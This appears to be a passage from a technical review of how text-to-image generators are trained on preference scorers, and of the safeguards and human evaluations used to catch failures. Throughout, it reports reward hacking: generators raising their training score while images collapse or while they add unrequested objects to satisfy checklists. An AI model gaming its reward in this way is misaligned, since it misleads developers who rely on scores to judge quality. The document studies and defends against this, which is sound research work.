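HP training seems to have brought a real gain, though smaller than one would expect from its score. HPS training brought little or none, despite nearly the same success on its own score. The weighted mix may even have made the images slightly worse. These estimates are rough. All the published percentages correspond to whole numbers of votes out of 93. If that was the size of each comparison, the 53% could be anywhere from about 37% to 69%, and only the result for HP is clearly above half.

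Training that goes far enough can leave the generator worse than it was before, as in the HPSv2 run in *Pref-GRPO*, which ended in collapse. Formal human studies seldom cover this stage, because developers usually stop earlier and test a version they consider good. The favourable results above also come from the teams that invented the methods. These results show that training on a score can please people, but not how often it does.

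Ratings of successive checkpoints would show where a gain turns into a loss. Lee and Ye come closest to providing them. They trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 with an existing method, DanceGRPO, and with their own, PCPO, which evens out how much each denoising step contributes to the update. They compared checkpoints with similar scores, because PCPO raised the score faster and a comparison after equal training would have been unfair. PCPO at epoch 120 was compared with DanceGRPO at epoch 180, which scored slightly lower, and at epoch 240, which scored slightly higher. They collected 297 responses for the first comparison and 332 for the second.

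People preferred PCPO's images in both comparisons. The second matters more because PCPO's generator had the lower score. So two generators with similar scores can differ visibly in quality, depending on how training raised the score. Lee and Ye stopped training at epoch 240 because further training damaged DanceGRPO's images and barely raised the score.

The study doesn't show whether people would have preferred DanceGRPO's epoch 180 to its epoch 240, or either to the original FLUX. On captions from COCO, both methods raised ImageReward, from 0.95 to 1.07 for DanceGRPO at epoch 180 and to 1.14 for PCPO. But CLIPScore fell from 0.382 to 0.373 and 0.369, respectively, so the generator whose images people preferred may have followed these captions slightly less well.

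## Safeguards in training and in reporting results

Stopping a training run before its images collapse limits the damage, but someone has to notice in time, and the scorer's flaws remain. Other safeguards change the reward or keep the generator closer to the original model. Arena's work on FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4 combines several of these and, unusually, checks the result with live public votes.

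### The Arena study

Ban and colleagues first trained FLUX.2-dev using only their preference model, which they had built from about five million votes. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared images from the trained and original generators on 1,000 prompts. It judged each pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as half a win. The trained generator won 50.7% of the time, no better than a tie. Its images looked at least as good as the original's but matched the prompts less well, and the match worsened as training went on. This can happen because a single score lets better lighting make up for a missing object.

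Ideogram 4 did much worse, winning only 26.6%, even though its training also rewarded rendering the requested text. Every Ideogram run included this reward because training tended to damage the model's lettering.

The checklist of yes/no questions about each prompt was no better as the only reward. FLUX.2-dev's win rate after training on it was 36.6%, because the images lost detail and often the requested style. Training on both rewards raised the win rate to 58.9%, but the generator learned to make requested things too obvious, since the checklist rewards their presence. One prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and the trained generator added a solid wooden horse on the table. The second checklist, on unwanted additions, addresses this fault.

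| Rewards used in training | FLUX.2-dev, Gemini | FLUX.2-dev, GPT-5.4 | Ideogram 4, Gemini | Ideogram 4, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% | 26.6% | 28.5% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 55.7% | 40.1% | 57.9% |
| Preference, faithfulness and constraints | 64.2% | 56.1% | 55.3% | 62.3% |
| The same, with vetoes | 63.5% | 56.7% | | |
| Average of the last two generators | 66.0% | 57.2% | | |

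The FLUX.2-dev figures have margins of error of about 2.5 points. Both judges rank preference-only training last. They disagree about much of the rest, including whether training on preference and faithfulness together made Ideogram 4 better or worse than the original.

#### How the rewards combine

The three rewards have different scales, and in a plain sum the one that varies most would dominate. Ban and colleagues therefore normalise each reward $a$ by its mean and standard deviation over the current batch of 1,152 images, then add the results with equal weights:

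$$z_i^{(a)} = \frac{r_i^{(a)} - \mu^{(a)}}{\sigma^{(a)}}$$

The evidence for separate normalisation is thin. In earlier work on Arena-T2I Hard, Ban and colleagues compared it with a plain weighted sum of a preference score and a checklist. The generator trained with normalisation won 51.3% of the comparisons, close to a tie.

Constraints apply only where the prompt leaves little room for invention. A Gemini model labelled about 31% of the 10,000 training prompts as strict, such as one for a pixel-art spaceship "with no background". It labelled "cat in red moccasins" as open, so extra scenery is not penalized for that prompt. When Ban and colleagues applied constraints to every prompt, backgrounds tended to go flat and the win rate was 60.5% instead of 64.2%. GPT-5.4's evaluations showed almost no difference from this change, but a large difference when PickScore replaced Arena's preference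 model. Two of the researchers also labelled 400 prompts. They agreed with the Gemini model on 89.5% of them, but disagreed with 20 of its 120 strict labels.

The vetoes came from a look at what had gone wrong. The researchers went through 205 failures of the best generator trained without them and found two recurring faults: garbled text that nobody had asked for, and photorealism where the prompt named another style. They wrote a detector question for each. If a detector finds a fault that matters for the prompt, $v_i = 1$, and the image loses any positive preference reward:

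$$\bar z_i = z_i - v_i \max(z_i, 0)$$

Suppose a prompt asks for a storybook illustration, but the generator produces a photorealistic image with a normalised preference score of 1.5 and a faithfulness score of 0.5. The image's total falls from 2.0 to 0.5. A faithful illustration with respective scores of 0.2 and 0.5 keeps its total of 0.7 and now ranks higher. Passing the detector adds nothing to the total, so training gives the generator no incentive to exploit the detector.

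When the researchers instead added the detectors' verdicts as a fourth reward, the win rate was 52.6%, compared with 63.5% when the verdicts were used as vetoes. The gap was wider with PickScore as the preference model, at 41.9% for the added reward and 57.1% for vetoes. These results are good evidence that detectors work better as vetoes than as a reward, but not that they should be used at all, because the version without detectors had a win rate of 64.2%.

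The vetoes did change which prompts the generator failed on. The version without vetoes clearly lost to the original on 204 prompts and the version with them on 234, but only 92 prompts were on both lists. Both runs used LoRA, so the researchers averaged the two sets of added weights in equal parts and got 66.0%. As a control, they averaged two checkpoints from the run with vetoes and got 64.4%, a difference within the margin of error. With PickScore, averaging across the two runs had a much clearer advantage, 62.6% to 56.1%.

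#### How many votes the preference model needs

To see what the preference model had gained from five million votes, Ban and colleagues repeated the run with preference, faithfulness and constraints, using versions of the model saved partway through its training.

| Pairs of images seen by the preference model | Win rate of the trained FLUX.2-dev |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 53.7% |
| About 100,000 | 60.7% |
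| About 500,000 | 61.1% |
| All, about 5.6 million | 64.2% |

Two thirds of the gain came with the first 100,000 pairs, which a well-funded research group could collect. The next 5.5 million pairs added 3.5 points.

Filtering the prompts mattered about as much. Training on 100,000 unfiltered Arena prompts gave a win rate 3.6 points lower than training on 10,000 filtered ones. The researchers also trained on a subset of 1,000 prompts, which they are releasing, using the public PickScore instead of their own model. The averaged generator's win rate was 61.5%, close to the 62.6% it reached with all 10,000.

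#### What live voters preferred

In Arena's live voting, the final FLUX.2-dev scored 69 points above its original version, and the trained Ideogram 4 scored about 20 points above its own. These gains can be converted to expected vote shares and used to check the two AI judges.

| Trained version | Expected share of live votes against the original | Gemini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev, no vetoes | 58% | 64.2% | 56.1% |
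| FLUX.2-dev, averaged | 60% | 66.0% | 57.2% |
| Ideogram 4 | 53% | 55.3% | 62.3% |

GPT-5.4's estimate was closer to the voters' results on FLUX.2-dev, while Gemini's was closer on Ideogram 4, where GPT-5.4 overestimated the gain by nearly ten points. A developer using only one of these judges would have correctly identified the direction of each change but estimated its size poorly.

Both gains exceed their margins of error, about 19 points for FLUX.2-dev and 14 for Ideogram 4. The 12-point difference between the two FLUX.2-dev versions is probably too small to show that averaging helped.

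The live votes show that the complete recipe beat the original generators. Voters never saw the preference-only generators or the versions missing a single component, so the evidence for each component comes from AI judges. Gemini models also wrote the checklists, labelled the prompts and expanded the evaluation prompts, so a Gemini judge may favour what the recipe rewards.

Other reasons for caution are that the researchers ran each configuration once, on two base models, and that the votes came from the platform most of them work for. They also chose the best of five checkpoints using the same 1,000 prompts on which they report results. If the five checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, this choice would add about 1.6 points. Every row of the first table benefits from it, so it affects comparisons between rows less.

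A test on 791 outside prompts from Multimodal RewardBench 2 avoids that problem. The averaged generator still came first, with 60.1%. But adding constraints to preference and faithfulness raised the win rate by only 0.7 points, from 55.6% to 56.3%, compared with more than five points on Arena's prompts. Ban and colleagues suggest that the outside prompts are simpler and less demanding.

### Other ways to restrain training

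#### The KL penalty

In the version of the KL penalty that Coste and colleagues used for text, an answer $a$ to a question $q$ earns

$$R(q, a) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(a \mid q)}$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the original. The penalty needs no knowledge of the scorer's flaws, which is both its appeal and its weakness, since it resists good changes as much as bad ones. With a quarter of the scorer's training labels flipped, Coste and colleagues needed a $\beta$ of 0.2 to stop quality from declining, and at that strength the model also improved much less.

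Image generators show the same limits. The runs on DiT-Reward and HPSv3 both used a KL penalty and still ended in reward hacking. Ban and colleagues list a small KL term among their standard settings, but preference-only training still deteriorated. A stronger penalty might have delayed the decline in each case while also reducing the gain.

#### Several scorers at once

If scorers make different mistakes, an image that fools one should get an ordinary score from the rest. How to combine the scores then matters. Coste and colleagues tried the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

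$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(R_i - \bar R\big)^2$$

Suppose five scorers give one answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 3, and give another 1.3 each. Ranking by the average puts the first answer ahead, 1.4 to 1.3, because of a single high score. Ranking by the lowest score puts the second ahead, 1.3 to 1. So does applying the disagreement penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$, which reduces the first answer's score to 1.08.

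In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules only reduced the decline in quality. Combining them with a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no noticeable loss of performance, whereas a single scorer needed a penalty twenty times as strong. These experiments used language models, with a larger reward model in place of human raters.

All five scorers were trained on the same data, so a mistake that was common in that data would have skewed all their scores. Public image scorers appear to have this problem. For Arena-T2I Hard, Ban and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. A Gemini judge preferred the trained model's images to the original's on only 38.2% of prompts. The researchers attribute this to a bias towards visual appeal that all four scorers share.

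People judged the four-scorer and ImageReward generators at least as harshly as Gemini did. In a blind study with 1,899 votes, they preferred the team's own generator, trained on PickScore and a checklist, to the original 55.9% of the time, to the four-scorer generator 70.2% and to the one trained on ImageReward 95.5%. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the four-scorer generator would win about 35% of votes against the original, and the ImageReward one about 6%. Gemini's judgments had given the ImageReward generator 32.8%, badly underestimating how much worse that training had made it.

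A weighted sum is the least cautious way to combine scores, and that study did not test using the lowest score instead. Ba and colleagues use a vision-language model to check for early signs of collapse. When the model detects them, it removes the scorer responsible and returns the generator to an earlier checkpoint. This method can only catch damage that the vision-language model recognises.

#### Learned criteria

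A checklist needs new questions for every prompt. *AutoRubric-T2I* instead learns one list of criteria for all prompts, from just 256 pairs of images that people had compared. A vision-language model explains why people might have preferred one image in each pair and turns its explanations into candidate criteria. A judge then gives every image a probability of "yes" on each criterion. Let $\Delta s_j$ be the difference between the two images on criterion $j$, and let $y$ be 1 if people chose the first image and −1 if they chose the second. The method finds weights $w_j$ that minimise

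$$\lambda \sum_j |w_j| + \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log\Big(1 + e^{-y \sum_j w_j \Delta s_j}\Big)$$

The first term pushes the weights of redundant criteria to zero. The method keeps only criteria with positive weights, so meeting one never lowers an image's score. It then collects the pairs that these criteria still get wrong, writes new criteria from them and repeats the fit.

With this list, Qwen3-VL-8B agreed with people on 62.5% of the text-to-image pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2, compared with 59.4% for HPSv3. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium initially scored 61.0 on the short prompts of UniGenBench++, a test of prompt-following. Training with HPSv3 as the reward lowered that score to 58.8, while training with criteria learned from HPSv3's own data raised it to 62.7. A developer can also read the criteria and delete a bad one, which is impossible with a single opaque score.

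Written criteria can still reward the wrong thing if they ignore how the questions depend on each other. Ban and colleagues trained a generator with the Arena-T2I Hard checklist but did not count questions that depend on a missing object as failed. That generator won 45.8% of comparisons with the standard version.

#### Pairwise rewards

*Pref-GRPO* replaces an image's score with the share of comparisons it wins against the other images for the same prompt. This avoids inflating tiny differences between scores, which the paper gives as the cause of the HPSv2 collapse. But if a judge orders four images consistently, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, however close the images are. If the judge consistently prefers the more saturated image, even slight differences in saturation would therefore produce the full range of rewards.

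The benefit therefore depends on whether the judge compares images better than it grades them. In tests for *AutoRubric-T2I*, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with people on 70.8% of pairs when it compared two images and 62.1% when it graded each alone, with ties counted as half. For Qwen3-VL-8B, which is less expensive to run as a judge during training, the figures were 59.4% and 58.0%. Comparing also requires more judgments. A group of 24 images, the size Ban and colleagues used, needs 24 grades or 276 pairwise comparisons, and 552 comparisons if the judge sees each pair in both orders to control for order effects.

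#### Anchoring the flow

The last of these safeguards targets a weakness in direct preference optimisation for flow-matching generators. Training on a pair of images lowers the generator's prediction error on the preferred image relative to its error on the rejected one. The generator can achieve this by getting much worse at the rejected image without getting better at the preferred one. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* that this pushes images out of the region the original generator had learned to produce, an effect they call manifold drift.

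Let $\ell_w$ be the squared prediction error on the preferred image at noise level $t$, and let $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ be the changes in error since the start of training on the preferred and rejected images. Their method, ThermoDPO, minimises the average of

$$\tau \log\Big(1 + e^{(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)/\tau} + e^{(1-t)^2 \ell_w/\tau}\Big)$$

The first exponential term encodes the preference. The second stays large until the generator predicts preferred images well, so the generator can no longer minimize the loss just by predicting rejected images worse. The temperature $\tau$ controls the balance between the two terms.

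Han and colleagues first tested this on points scattered over a curved surface with two preferred bumps. At its most aggressive setting, ordinary preference training put 92% of the points above or below the bumps, but none on the surface. A scorer that checked only horizontal position would have counted that 92% as successes. Adding a KL-style penalty kept 87% of the points on the surface but moved only 52% into the preferred areas. ThermoDPO reached 92% on the surface and 93% in the preferred areas.

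They then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text, using pairs ranked by a text reader. They did not use the other three scores in training.

| Training method | Text accuracy | GenEval | HPSv3 | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 | 3.03 |
| Preference pairs | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 | 2.89 |
| Preference pairs with KL-style penalty | 0.92 | 0.62 | 8.58 | 3.09 |
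| ThermoDPO | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 | 3.16 |
| Ordinary training on preferred images only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 | 3.19 |

ThermoDPO clearly beats plain preference training. But the simplest method, in the bottom row, did better on every score outside the training reward, though its text accuracy was somewhat lower. This casts some doubt on the theory's practical value. The KL-style penalty also scores respectably in this table, but Han and colleagues report a noticeable loss of image quality that none of the three outside scores clearly shows.

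### Why held-out scorers are weak checks

A held-out scorer can only detect errors that it doesn't share with the scorer used in training. Write the two scores as

$$s_A = q + b + e_A, \qquad s_B = q + b + e_B$$

where $q$ is quality as people see it, $b$ is a bias that both scorers have, and $e_A$ and $e_B$ are their separate errors. Suppose that training on $A$ lowers $q$ by 0.5 and raises $b$ and $e_A$ by 1 each. Score $A$ rises by 1.5. Score $B$, which had no role in training, rises by 0.5 and seems to confirm an improvement, although people would see a decline.

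Metrics can share a bias that comes from their training data, such as the priority HPSv2's annotators gave to looks, or from the network they are built on. PickScore, HPSv2 and the Aesthetic Score all use CLIP, so none of them is a good check on word order.

*Seeing Through Preferences* (Bansal, Srivastava and Karande, 2026) shows how hard it is to keep the scorers used in evaluation independent of those used in training. Its method, PrefLens, creates extra training pairs by damaging preferred images with noise, blur and distortion, then uses ImageReward and a version of the Aesthetic Score to decide which pairs to keep. To guard against circular results, the paper also reports scores from three held-out scorers: PickScore, HPSv2 and a second version of the Aesthetic Score built on a smaller network. This is better than no precaution, but the two versions of the Aesthetic Score are closely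 related, and all three held-out scorers rely on CLIP.

In this case people broadly agreed with the scorers. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, the trained SDXL beat the original 87.6% of the time according to HPSv2 and 69.6% according to PickScore. Three annotators ranked its images against those from the original and from a generator trained on ordinary preference pairs. They ranked the trained SDXL first 60.3% of the time and the original first 19.7%. If choices among three follow the Bradley–Terry pattern, the trained SDXL would win about 75% of direct comparisons with the original. The human ranking was needed to show that HPSv2 overstated the win rate here and PickScore slightly understated it.

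The choice of held-out scorer can also determine the conclusion, as it would have for the CLIP-trained generator of Ba and colleagues. A held-out scorer is more useful when it measures something different from the training reward and uses a different base model and different raters. For example, a generator trained on visual appeal could be scored with a checklist.

### How much human checking studies do

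Human checks range from tests that take an afternoon to public leaderboards. The last column of the table gives the smallest share of wins that would differ significantly from an even split at the 5% level, assuming one independent vote per prompt and no tied votes. For the live votes, that share comes from the published margins.

| Study | Who judged | Size | Smallest convincing share |
|---|---|---|---|
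| Han and colleagues | One of the researchers | 30 prompts | 70% |
| Bansal and colleagues | Three annotators | 100 samples from each of three benchmarks | 61% |
| Ban and colleagues (Arena-T2I Hard) | Human voters, in a blind study | About 300 prompts per rival | 56% |
| Ban and colleagues (live votes) | Visitors to Arena | Margins of 13 to 14 Elo points | 53% |

A check on 30 prompts can reveal a severe failure, but it would miss most real improvements. A researcher who serves as an annotator may also recognise the style of the team's own method.

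Many raters can't make up for few prompts. For *AutoRubric-T2I*, 30 annotators each chose the best of four images on 20 prompts. They picked the method's image 44.8% of the time, where chance would give 25%. The published margin of about four points is what 600 independent choices would give. But people who look at the same images tend to agree, so the choices aren't independent. If $m$ people judge each prompt and their votes have a correlation of $\rho$, the votes are worth fewer independent ones by a factor of

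$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

The 65.3% agreement among ImageReward's annotators corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.31. With 30 people per prompt, the factor is about 10, so the 600 choices would be equivalent to about 60 independent ones, and the margin of error would be closer to 13 points. The result would still beat chance, though less convincingly.

### What an adequate report would contain

The most important result to report is a blind human comparison between the trained generator and the original, on prompts not used in training or in choosing the checkpoint. A second comparison, with the simplest rival method, shows whether the new part of the training method helped. Arena's live votes provide only the first comparison.

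A report also needs the following:

- The training score should stand apart from the others. Han and colleagues rank methods by an average gain that includes text accuracy, the quantity they trained on. ThermoDPO leads with 16.0%, ahead of 13.1% for ordinary training on preferred images. Without text accuracy, the order reverses, with 5.5% for ThermoDPO and 9.0% for ordinary training.
- For each held-out scorer, readers need its base network and the source of its human labels.
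- Prompt match and looks need separate figures, since a gain in one can hide a loss in the other.
- Ratings of several checkpoints, including some past the best one, show how close the chosen version is to collapse.
- Several images per prompt, shown together, reveal a loss of variety.
- The raters' instructions, their number, their agreement and the treatment of ties belong in the report, as do their links to the researchers.
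- If the researchers release the images and individual votes, others can repeat the check with newer scorers after the current ones have drifted.

The number of votes depends on how small an improvement the developer wants to detect. Let $p$ be the true share of people who prefer the trained generator. A two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the preference if the number of independent votes is at least

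$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

For a 55% win rate, the numerator is about 1.40 and the denominator is 0.05, so $n$ is about 783 votes. A 60% win rate requires 194 votes, and 30 votes are enough only if the true win rate is about 75%. Raising the chance of detection to 90% increases the requirement for a 55% win rate to about 1,050 votes.

The design that needs the fewest votes collects one on each of 783 prompts. With three votes per prompt and the same $\rho$ of 0.31, the study would need only about 420 prompts but 1,260 votes. A sensible compromise is to collect one vote on most prompts and several on a subset to measure agreement.

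An AI judge needs slightly fewer prompts for the same test, because conflicting verdicts count as half and reduce the spread. The intervals that Ban and colleagues report imply about 570. A test of that size would detect the judge's preference, which differed from voters' preference by nearly ten points in their results for Ideogram 4.

All of these numbers describe one trained generator. If runs of the same method varied in true win rate by three points around their average, a single run at 55% could easily come from a method that averages 50%. More votes on that run would not help, so a claim about the method needs several runs with different random seeds.
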